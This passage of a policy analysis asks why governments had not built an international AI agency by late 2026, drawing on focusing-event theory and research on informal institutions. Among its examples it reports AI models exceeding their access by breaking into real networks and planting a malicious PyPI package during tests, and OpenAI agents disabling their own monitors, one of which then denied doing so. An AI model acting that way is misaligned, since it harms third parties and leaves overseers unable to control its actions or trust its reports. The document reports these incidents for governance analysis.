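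Many disasters lead to no change in policy. The Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a long deadlock in the US Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, but school shootings get enormous attention in the United States and seldom lead to new laws. DeLeo and colleagues cite research suggesting that a single event rarely creates an opportunity for change, and that such opportunities more often follow a series of similar events. The opportunity lasts only while the public and the media are still thinking about the disaster.

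Most of this research covers domestic policy, especially in the United States. An international institution is a harder case because a disaster has to worry several governments at once.

### Disasters with and without new institutions

| Event | What governments created | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Hotline between Washington and Moscow | 8 months |
| Three Mile Island nuclear accident, March 1979 | Voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents | Almost 6 years |
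| Bhopal gas leak, December 1984 | Treaty on industrial accidents | Over 8 years |
| Chernobyl nuclear accident, April 1986 | Treaties on notification and assistance | 5 months |
| September 11 attacks, 2001 | UN Counter-Terrorism Committee | 17 days |
| Collapse of Lehman Brothers, September 2008 | Financial Stability Board | Under 7 months |
| Fukushima nuclear accident, March 2011 | Non-binding declaration on reactor safety | Almost 4 years |
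| Covid-19, from January 2020 | Pandemic agreement | Over 5 years |

The speed of the response to Chernobyl is the best evidence for the theory. The IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents in January 1985, and governments were in no hurry to make them binding. The reactor exploded on April 26, 1986. On September 26 the IAEA's members adopted a convention that turned much the same ideas into legal duties, and it came into force a month later.

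The 2008 financial crisis is nearly as good an example. Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank, failed on September 15, 2008, and G20 leaders agreed on April 2, 2009, to create the Financial Stability Board. They built it from the Financial Stability Forum, a smaller group that the G7 had set up in 1999 after a financial crisis in Asia. In both cases governments had an existing organization to strengthen and people who already knew what they wanted it to do.

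The number of deaths does not explain which disasters led to quick action. The Bhopal leak killed thousands of people within days, while about 30 died in the first months after Chernobyl. But the gas stayed in one Indian city, and the fallout reached most of Europe. After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed a binding change to the treaty on nuclear safety, but countries including the United States and Russia opposed it.

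Covid-19 was far worse than any of these, yet negotiators took more than five years to agree on a treaty. DeLeo and colleagues argue that the pandemic was a poor example of a focusing event, because experts had long expected one and it developed over months in many places. They found that it greatly affected what Congress and the American media discussed, but by early 2021 they saw little sign that policymakers had learned lessons they would apply to similar dangers.

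Governments have also created institutions without a disaster. Delegates founded ICAO in 1944 to prepare for the postwar growth of civil aviation. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to deal with money laundering, a chronic problem. States signed the first treaty on protecting the ozone layer in March 1985, two months before scientists published the discovery of the ozone hole. WAICO and the UN's scientific panel on AI did not need a disaster either. A crisis is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for creating an institution, though it can make governments accept within months proposals they had refused for years.

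### The UN Advisory Body's thresholds

When the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence advised against an agency in 2024, it pointed out that the world wars had led to the modern international system. It named three possible thresholds for reconsidering:

- the prospect that somebody will develop AI systems that people cannot control or contain;
- the deployment of systems that nobody can trace back to a person, company or state;
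- signs that AI systems have qualities suggesting the emergence of superintelligence, which the body did not see in the systems of 2024.

None of these requires anyone to be harmed, and the first requires only a prospect. But the advisory body gave no test for deciding whether AI had crossed a threshold. It suggested that the scientific panel could commission research on the question, and it left the decision to member states.

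### Break-ins during tests

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations during cybersecurity tests. It found a fourth case in August. The models had been instructed that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic later reran parts of the test with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model continued much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model had stopped its attack after identifying its target as real, but it continued in most reruns.

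These incidents partly met the first threshold. Anthropic called the behaviour reckless, but found that the models kept to their assigned tasks, worked alone and did not hide what they were doing. It also thought that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. Anthropic could have contained these systems but failed to, which is less alarming than a system that nobody can contain.

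The second threshold was further away, because Anthropic knew exactly which models were responsible once it looked. But the fourth incident had happened in January, so it had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that by September, models from OpenAI, Google and Meta had also reached real systems during tests, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, the model took unauthorized actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

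In response, AISI tightened the security of its tests, and the European Commission questioned Anthropic and OpenAI and prepared formal investigations. Further responses came in late September, when 21 countries asked UN members to consider a new international body, the Security Council discussed AI safety, and the United States and China agreed on their incident channel.

It is hard to say how much of this the break-ins caused. In *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, Forlini (2026) traces the alarm in the United States that month to a post by a former Anthropic researcher, who wrote that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Sam Altman told an interviewer that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety. On September 14, the day Trump dismissed calls for new safeguards, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the American debate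 "fear-mongering". Fear of a future catastrophe seems to have done at least as much as any actual incident to bring AI before world leaders.

### Agents that disabled their monitors

On October 20 OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had weakened the systems that watch for misbehaviour, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). On October 3 an agent instructed not to send messages on the company's chat app took this as permission to turn off alerts to the security team. Three days later a second agent removed its own monitor while copying code, then told a programmer that it had not, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). OpenAI had also seen several agents launch software with monitoring switched off, but did not know whether they were following instructions too eagerly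 or tended to avoid being watched.

These cases did less damage than the break-ins, but they are more relevant to the first threshold because monitoring is one of the main ways a company keeps control of its agents. Better instructions may fix the behaviour if it came from a clumsy reading of instructions, but if it was a tendency to evade monitoring, and later models have it more strongly, an uncontrollable system becomes much more realistic.

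No government is publicly known to have taken a specific step in response. The Korea Times noted that Trump, advised by executives such as Nvidia's Jensen Huang, had urged the industry to police itself. The cases were also unlikely to alarm the public because they happened inside one company, which found them itself and reported no harm to outsiders.

### The December cyber results

AISI's hardest cyber test, Zero Energy, is a simulated company network that took five months to build. Its designers followed good security practice and did not deliberately leave a way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the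 test to last much longer.

According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the institute ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so the public versions should be less dangerous. But AISI thought the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate the model "Critical" for cyber capability. Under OpenAI's rules, a model can qualify for that rating if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

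Of the three developments, this one is closest to the third threshold, because the model did work that normally needs a skilled team. But it did only one kind of work, which is well short of superintelligence. The word "superintelligence" has also become less useful as a warning now that the White House uses it for AI in general.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded on the day AISI published the results. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), it told all organizations to reassess their defences. By December 5, only four days later, no government had publicly proposed an international response.

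None of these three developments involved a system that nobody could trace. Ordinary crime came closer. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC had seen many more AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency blamed the spread of hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. An investigator might never find out who ran an agent built this way. But people were directing these attacks, and the NCSC said the attacks exploited known weaknesses and gave attackers no new abilities.

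### Is there still no crisis?

AI had no obvious equivalent of Chernobyl from 2023 to 2025, so the lack of a crisis explains those years reasonably well, but it explains the second half of 2026 less well. The advisory body's first threshold required only the prospect of uncontrollable systems. In September 2026, the UN's scientific panel published a brief whose title stated that the main risk factors for losing control of AI had come together that year. Governments that wanted to reopen the question of an agency had good grounds, and 21 governments did ask for something like that.

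By Birkland's definition, though, the incidents of 2026 were weak focusing events. They showed that much greater harm was possible but did little harm themselves, and they left no destruction for television crews to film. The public usually heard about them weeks or months later from the company responsible, which also explained what had gone wrong and how it would fix it. Companies also dealt with the immediate danger themselves. Xiao notes that a freely available Chinese model reportedly helped contain the OpenAI agent that got into Hugging Face.

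It may also be too early to conclude that the incidents led to nothing. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on July 21. If governments moved as fast as they did after Chernobyl, they would have a treaty by December 21. At the pace at which they created the Financial Stability Board, they would have a new body by early February 2027. Neither looks likely, because no negotiations had begun by early December. But a series of incidents can change policy when a single incident does not, and more incidents may follow.

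A long series of crises could also make people pay less attention. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* compared Google searches about 18 hurricanes, six each from before, during and after the Covid-19 pandemic, and found that public interest fell during the pandemic and stayed lower afterward. The sample is small and hurricanes differ in how much damage they do, so this only hints at what might happen with AI.

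By late 2026, the lack of a bigger disaster was no longer enough to explain why governments had not acted. Kingdon's three conditions suggest a better explanation. Presidents and the Security Council were paying attention to AI, and researchers had written detailed solutions, including a full draft treaty, but the politics were unfavourable, above all in Washington. A bigger disaster might change the politics.

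### An explanation that cannot lose

Someone who believes that only a crisis will produce an international AI agency can dismiss any incident that doesn't lead to one as too small, even if an AI system shut down hospitals in three countries. The explanation would then fit any possible history, so it wouldn't help explain why these agencies were never built.

DeLeo and colleagues partly avoid this problem by using an event's features to judge whether it is a potential focusing event, before anyone knows the result. Proponents of the crisis explanation could do the same for AI. Chernobyl and Bhopal suggest that visible harm across borders matters more than the number of deaths. Proponents could reasonably predict that governments will start negotiating a binding agreement within a year of an AI accident that visibly disrupts essential services in several rich countries. If such an accident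 happened and no negotiations began within a year, the explanation would have failed. By that standard, the incidents of 2026 do not refute it. The Medicare breach in Australia crossed a border, but its effects were minor.

Officials would also have to decide what counts as one event. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites the EU's rules for computer incidents at banks, which set numerical thresholds and add together incidents with the same root cause. Anthropic's four incidents all happened in tests built by the same outside partner, with the same kind of misconfiguration. Under a similar rule for AI, officials might have had to treat them as one larger event rather than dismiss each as minor.

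### Waiting for a disaster, or acting in a hurry

Waiting for a crisis assumes that people will survive it and be able to learn from it. Diplomats had five months after Chernobyl to write a convention because the accident was over. They would not have that time if an AI system had escaped control and was still spreading, and the advisory body warned in 2024 that a response might come too late. Even a smaller emergency would go badly without preparation. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) warns that the people involved would be having essential conversations for the first time, or without knowing how the others were thinking.

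Researchers have considered whether a harmless demonstration could serve as the trigger instead of a disaster. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists among its open questions how people might set up controlled scenarios that serve as convincing warning shots. The December test by AISI, a government body, was close to such a demonstration, though the institute built it to measure the models. It showed that an AI model could break into a well-defended network for the price of a restaurant meal. The first official response was sensible advice to improve security, but it did not create an international institution.

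Acting during a crisis has its own dangers. DeLeo and colleagues note that events do not always lead to the right policy, and that new laws often just give more money to existing programmes. The response to September 11 shows a more serious danger. Seventeen days after the attacks, the UN Security Council ordered every country to make financing terrorism a crime and created a committee to monitor compliance. The Council did not define terrorism, and human rights groups later complained that governments were using their new laws against political opponents. An AI agency founded in a similar panic might get sweeping powers over computing with few limits on their use. It might also prepare for the wrong danger, for example by policing cyberattacks when the next disaster is biological.

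Governments could reduce both risks by agreeing on a text before they needed it, as they did with the guidelines the IAEA published in 1985. By late 2026 no government had adopted any of the draft AI treaties as a basis for negotiation.

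## Slow founding and the preference for informal bodies

Two more explanations have little to do with AI itself. The first is that states take so long to found international organizations that three and a half years is too short a time to judge. The second is that governments now create few organizations with a treaty and permanent staff, and prefer to meet informally or give new tasks to existing bodies.

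### The nuclear timetable

In June 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy. If OpenAI's May 2023 proposal is the AI equivalent, early December 2026 corresponds to late December 1949. By then the Soviet Union had tested its first bomb, the UN commission discussing the plan had suspended its work, and nobody was drafting a charter for an agency.

| Nuclear event | Year | Years after the Baruch Plan | Same point for AI |
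|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA begins work | 1957 | 11 | 2034 |
| First safeguards document | 1961 | 15 | 2038 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1968 | 22 | 2045 |
| Additional Protocol | 1997 | 51 | 2074 |

States agreed on the Additional Protocol after inspectors had missed a secret weapons programme in Iraq.

The IAEA grew out of a proposal that President Dwight Eisenhower made to the UN General Assembly on December 8, 1953, after the Baruch Plan had failed. States approved the agency's statute less than three years later, and the agency came into being in July 1957. If an AI agency followed the same timetable from OpenAI's proposal, states would approve its charter in April 2026, and it would open in January 2027. Counting from the failed Baruch Plan instead would put the opening in 2034.

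Comparing OpenAI's proposal to Eisenhower's speech is generous to OpenAI, because Eisenhower led a nuclear power and offered to contribute uranium. The closest equivalent for AI to an official proposal is the September 2026 statement in which 21 countries asked UN members to consider a new body. If an agency followed that statement as quickly as the IAEA followed Eisenhower's speech, it would be founded in May 2030.

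The length of the delay depends heavily on the starting point chosen, so it is more useful to compare what governments did in the meantime. By the summer of 1955, less than two years after Eisenhower spoke, eight governments had a draft statute to show the others. No group of governments is publicly known to be drafting a charter for an agency to inspect or license frontier AI.

### Other founding times

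CERN took less time to found than the IAEA if the IAEA's founding is counted from the Baruch Plan, but more if it is counted from Eisenhower's proposal. The physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a European laboratory in December 1949. Governments set up a provisional council in early 1952 and signed a convention in July 1953, and the convention took effect in September 1954. At that pace, governments would sign the convention for a joint AI project proposed in May 2023 in December 2026, and the project would formally exist in early 2028. Europe's EFAI laboratory, launched on December 2, is therefore roughly on CERN's schedule, though it is too small to build frontier models.

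The Council of Europe's AI convention took about five years to reach signature, even though it has no international inspectors. A committee began studying whether a treaty was feasible in 2019, and a second one formed in 2022 to negotiate it, according to Daily Sabah's *UK, EU, US ink 1st international treaty on artificial intelligence*. States began signing in September 2024. The European Union ratified it in May 2026, according to the Dutch government's treaty database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

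Scientific bodies can take longer still. *International AI Institutions* cites Roberts's objection that AI was not ready for a panel like the IPCC, which followed almost two decades of multilateral assessments. The UN created a similar panel for AI in August 2025 without such long preparation, about seven years after France and Canada proposed the idea. The panel is new, and its reports may turn out to be weak.

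These cases help explain why no new agency was operating by late 2026. They explain much less well why governments had not started negotiating one, since the founders of the IAEA and CERN were well into negotiations after three and a half years.

### Fewer treaties, more informal groups

*Cooperation under Autonomy* (Vabulas and Snidal, 2020) defines an informal intergovernmental organization as a group of three or more states, such as the G7 or G20, whose senior representatives meet repeatedly and share explicit expectations, but which has no treaty or secretariat. A formal organization has a legal agreement and a permanent staff. Vabulas and Snidal found 149 informal organizations created since 1815. Their number has grown quickly since the 1980s, while the number of formal organizations levelled off in the 1990s. Biersteker and colleagues (2021) found much the same trend in a dataset that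 also includes groups with private members.

Formal organizations are still the majority. *The New Terrain of Global Governance* classes about a third of the organizations now operating as informal, using a broader definition that includes any organization with a non-binding founding text. The standard list of formal organizations, Correlates of War's *Intergovernmental Organizations (v3)*, stops at 2014, so it cannot show whether the plateau lasted into the years when governments were discussing AI.

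The finding most relevant to AI is that about 32% of the informal organizations deal mainly with security, compared with 4% of the formal ones. Vabulas and Snidal suggest this is because governments guard their independence most closely on security, want to keep some discussions secret, and expect their coalitions to change. All three reasons apply to frontier AI, at least for governments that treat it as a source of military power.

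The summit series fits the definition of an informal body, but most of the new AI bodies do not. The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue are additions to the UN, an existing formal organization. The network of testing institutes brings together technical agencies rather than senior politicians, and the planned US-China incident channel has only two members. Informal summits are just one of several ways governments have avoided founding treaty organizations for AI.

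Cost is another reason for governments to avoid founding a formal body. The UN's regular budget for 2026 is $3.45 billion, about 7% less than the year before, and it funds over 2,000 fewer posts. Members ended 2025 owing a record $1.57 billion, and the United States owed the most. In January 2026 the United States also announced that it would leave 66 international organizations, nearly half of them connected with the UN. A Secretary-General who is cutting staff will find it hard to ask for a new agency, and the UN Advisory Body had already found little support for an expensive one. But a group of willing states could still pay for an agency themselves. The IAEA's regular budget is a little over €400 million a year, which the 21 countries behind September's statement could easily afford.

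### The regime complex

The Carnegie Endowment paper that predicted a regime complex for AI, with many overlapping bodies and none in charge, described this arrangement as partly an advantage. Separate bodies can work on science, access and military uses at the same time. Each can choose its members, so a small group can proceed where 193 states would deadlock. Governments can begin with declarations and norms while treaties are out of reach.

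The paper also described the risk that, without coordination, the bodies would duplicate some work and leave other work undone. Governments that dislike one forum can turn to another or create a rival, which, according to the paper, is particularly common between adversaries such as the United States and China.

Both problems were visible in 2026. Tanner and colleagues recount that within about six weeks that summer, the G7 met AI executives in France, the UN held its first Global Dialogue, the UN's telecommunications agency ran two more meetings, and China prepared its own conference in Shanghai. Yet during those weeks, no international body was responsible for telling Australia that an AI agent had entered its Medicare portal.

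The Carnegie forecast was accurate, but it explains only why one organization was unlikely to do everything, not why nobody fills the four gaps. Climate change also has a regime complex, which the paper lists as including two major treaties and the Green Climate Fund, a body with a board, a staff and billions of dollars. A regime complex for AI could include an inspection agency and a similar fund.

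### Summits without a secretariat

The AI summits show how an informal body works in practice. According to Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, the series had hosts lined up through 2028 as of July 2026, but its governance was still informal, each host set the agenda for its own summit, and the secretariat was improvised. They thought these arrangements limited the series' long-term effect on policy.

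Much about a summit depends on its host, including the name. Britain held an AI Safety Summit in 2023, France an AI Action Summit in 2025 and India an AI Impact Summit in 2026. At Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised that by the French summit they would publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Several did, but the summits had no permanent staff to check the frameworks or chase late companies, and France had chosen a much wider agenda. A small secretariat could have checked the frameworks without having any power over the companies.

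Velasco and colleagues recommend a more durable secretariat, coordinated agendas, two tracks of participation, and separate technical meetings so that the growing public event does not crowd out work on frontier AI. None of this requires a treaty, but hosts would lose some freedom to shape the summit, and the chance to do so is one reason governments volunteer.

### WAICO as a test

WAICO fits neither explanation well. China proposed it on July 26, 2025, according to CGTN (2026), and its founders signed the treaty 355 days later.

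The founders saved time by asking little of members. According to Magliveras, the agreement leaves most procedures for later. It borrows its scale of contributions from the Universal Postal Union, so members did not have to negotiate their own. It also enters into force after three ratifications, whereas the IAEA's statute needed 18, including at least three from a list of five countries with advanced nuclear programmes. China has ratified the agreement and Russia's government has accepted it, so one more country may be enough.

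With that low threshold, WAICO could start with three members, and two would make a quorum. Magliveras calculates that one vote could then carry a decision, although the other member present would have to abstain. He warns that WAICO would look more like a bilateral arrangement than an international organization until others ratified.

WAICO therefore shows that a treaty need not take many years, but it is weaker evidence about a treaty with inspectors, because its negotiators would have to agree on what the inspectors could see. Setting up the organization has also been slower than getting the treaty signed. SESEC reported that WAICO was still settling its leadership after the signing ceremony, and it had not begun work by early December. Blablová thinks that, on present evidence, WAICO mostly groups together AI projects that China already ran with individual countries. If so, its members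 have set up a formal organization but have not yet given it much substance.

WAICO's membership fits the research in one respect, since 13 of its first 37 members are African. Vabulas and Snidal found that rich and large states belong to the largest number of informal bodies and that African states have been the slowest to adopt them, perhaps because a formal organization's staff can provide technical help and aid. Countries that want this help have reason to prefer an organization with a budget. A meeting may suit countries that fear restrictions better, and the preference for informality seems to be strongest among the governments that an enforcement agency would most need to bind.

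### What an informal body could do

Informal bodies can perform some of the functions of the unbuilt institutions well. The Missile Technology Control Regime has no treaty, but its 35 members follow a common export policy for a detailed list of equipment. The Proliferation Security Initiative has no headquarters but has organized significant seizures of weapons shipments. The Financial Action Task Force, the main precedent for jurisdictional certification, has a secretariat but no founding treaty. A group of governments could certify one another's AI rules in the same way. A foreign inspector would need a firmer legal basis to enter a company's data centre, as would an international authority to refuse a licence.

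Emergency notification is the task best suited to an informal body. In 1997 the G8 set up a 24-hour network of police contacts for computer crime. Governments could create a similar network for AI incidents. Each would name a contact office and require companies to report incidents to it, and the governments would agree on when to call each other.

A joint frontier project could not stay informal for long, because it would need a legal entity to own the chips, employ the researchers and take responsibility if a model were stolen. That entity might be a non-profit like EFAI instead of a treaty organization. Distribution does not require a treaty either, since Gavi began as a partnership without one and has spent billions of dollars on vaccines. If donors financed it, states that want a fund for AI could copy that arrangement without waiting for the General Assembly.

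### Stepping stones or substitutes

Informal bodies sometimes lead to formal ones. Four years after the G8 created its network of police contact points, a Council of Europe treaty on cybercrime required every country that joined to have one. The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, a series of Cold War meetings, became a permanent organization in the 1990s.

Informal bodies do not usually become formal organizations. By 2017, 94 of the 149 that Vabulas and Snidal studied were still purely informal, and 19 had ended without a replacement. Only 11 had acquired both a treaty and a secretariat, which took more than 20 years on average. At that pace, the AI summits would become a formal organization after 2043. The share that converts may eventually be higher, because the bodies that remained informal were only 19 years old on average. But the G7, whose founders planned its 1975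 summit as a single event, has gone half a century without a treaty or a secretariat of its own.

In an earlier paper, *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)* (2014), Vabulas and Snidal predicted that informal bodies are likely to support formal ones when governments are very unsure about the problem and about what other governments want, because talking is an easy way to find a solution that a formal organization can then carry out. They predicted that informal bodies are likely to replace formal ones when governments want speed, flexibility, ambiguity or weaker enforcement.

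Both descriptions fit AI. The first British summit commissioned an expert report under Yoshua Bengio, who now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, so informal cooperation on science seems to have helped create a more permanent body. The second description fits enforcement better, at least for the United States, which accepts talks about AI risks but rejects international control. A government that chose an informal body to avoid binding rules has no reason to make it formal later unless its view of the danger changes.

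The next hosts could still make the summits more useful. A secretariat seems a more realistic goal than a treaty, since 21 of the informal bodies added only a secretariat and four added only a treaty.
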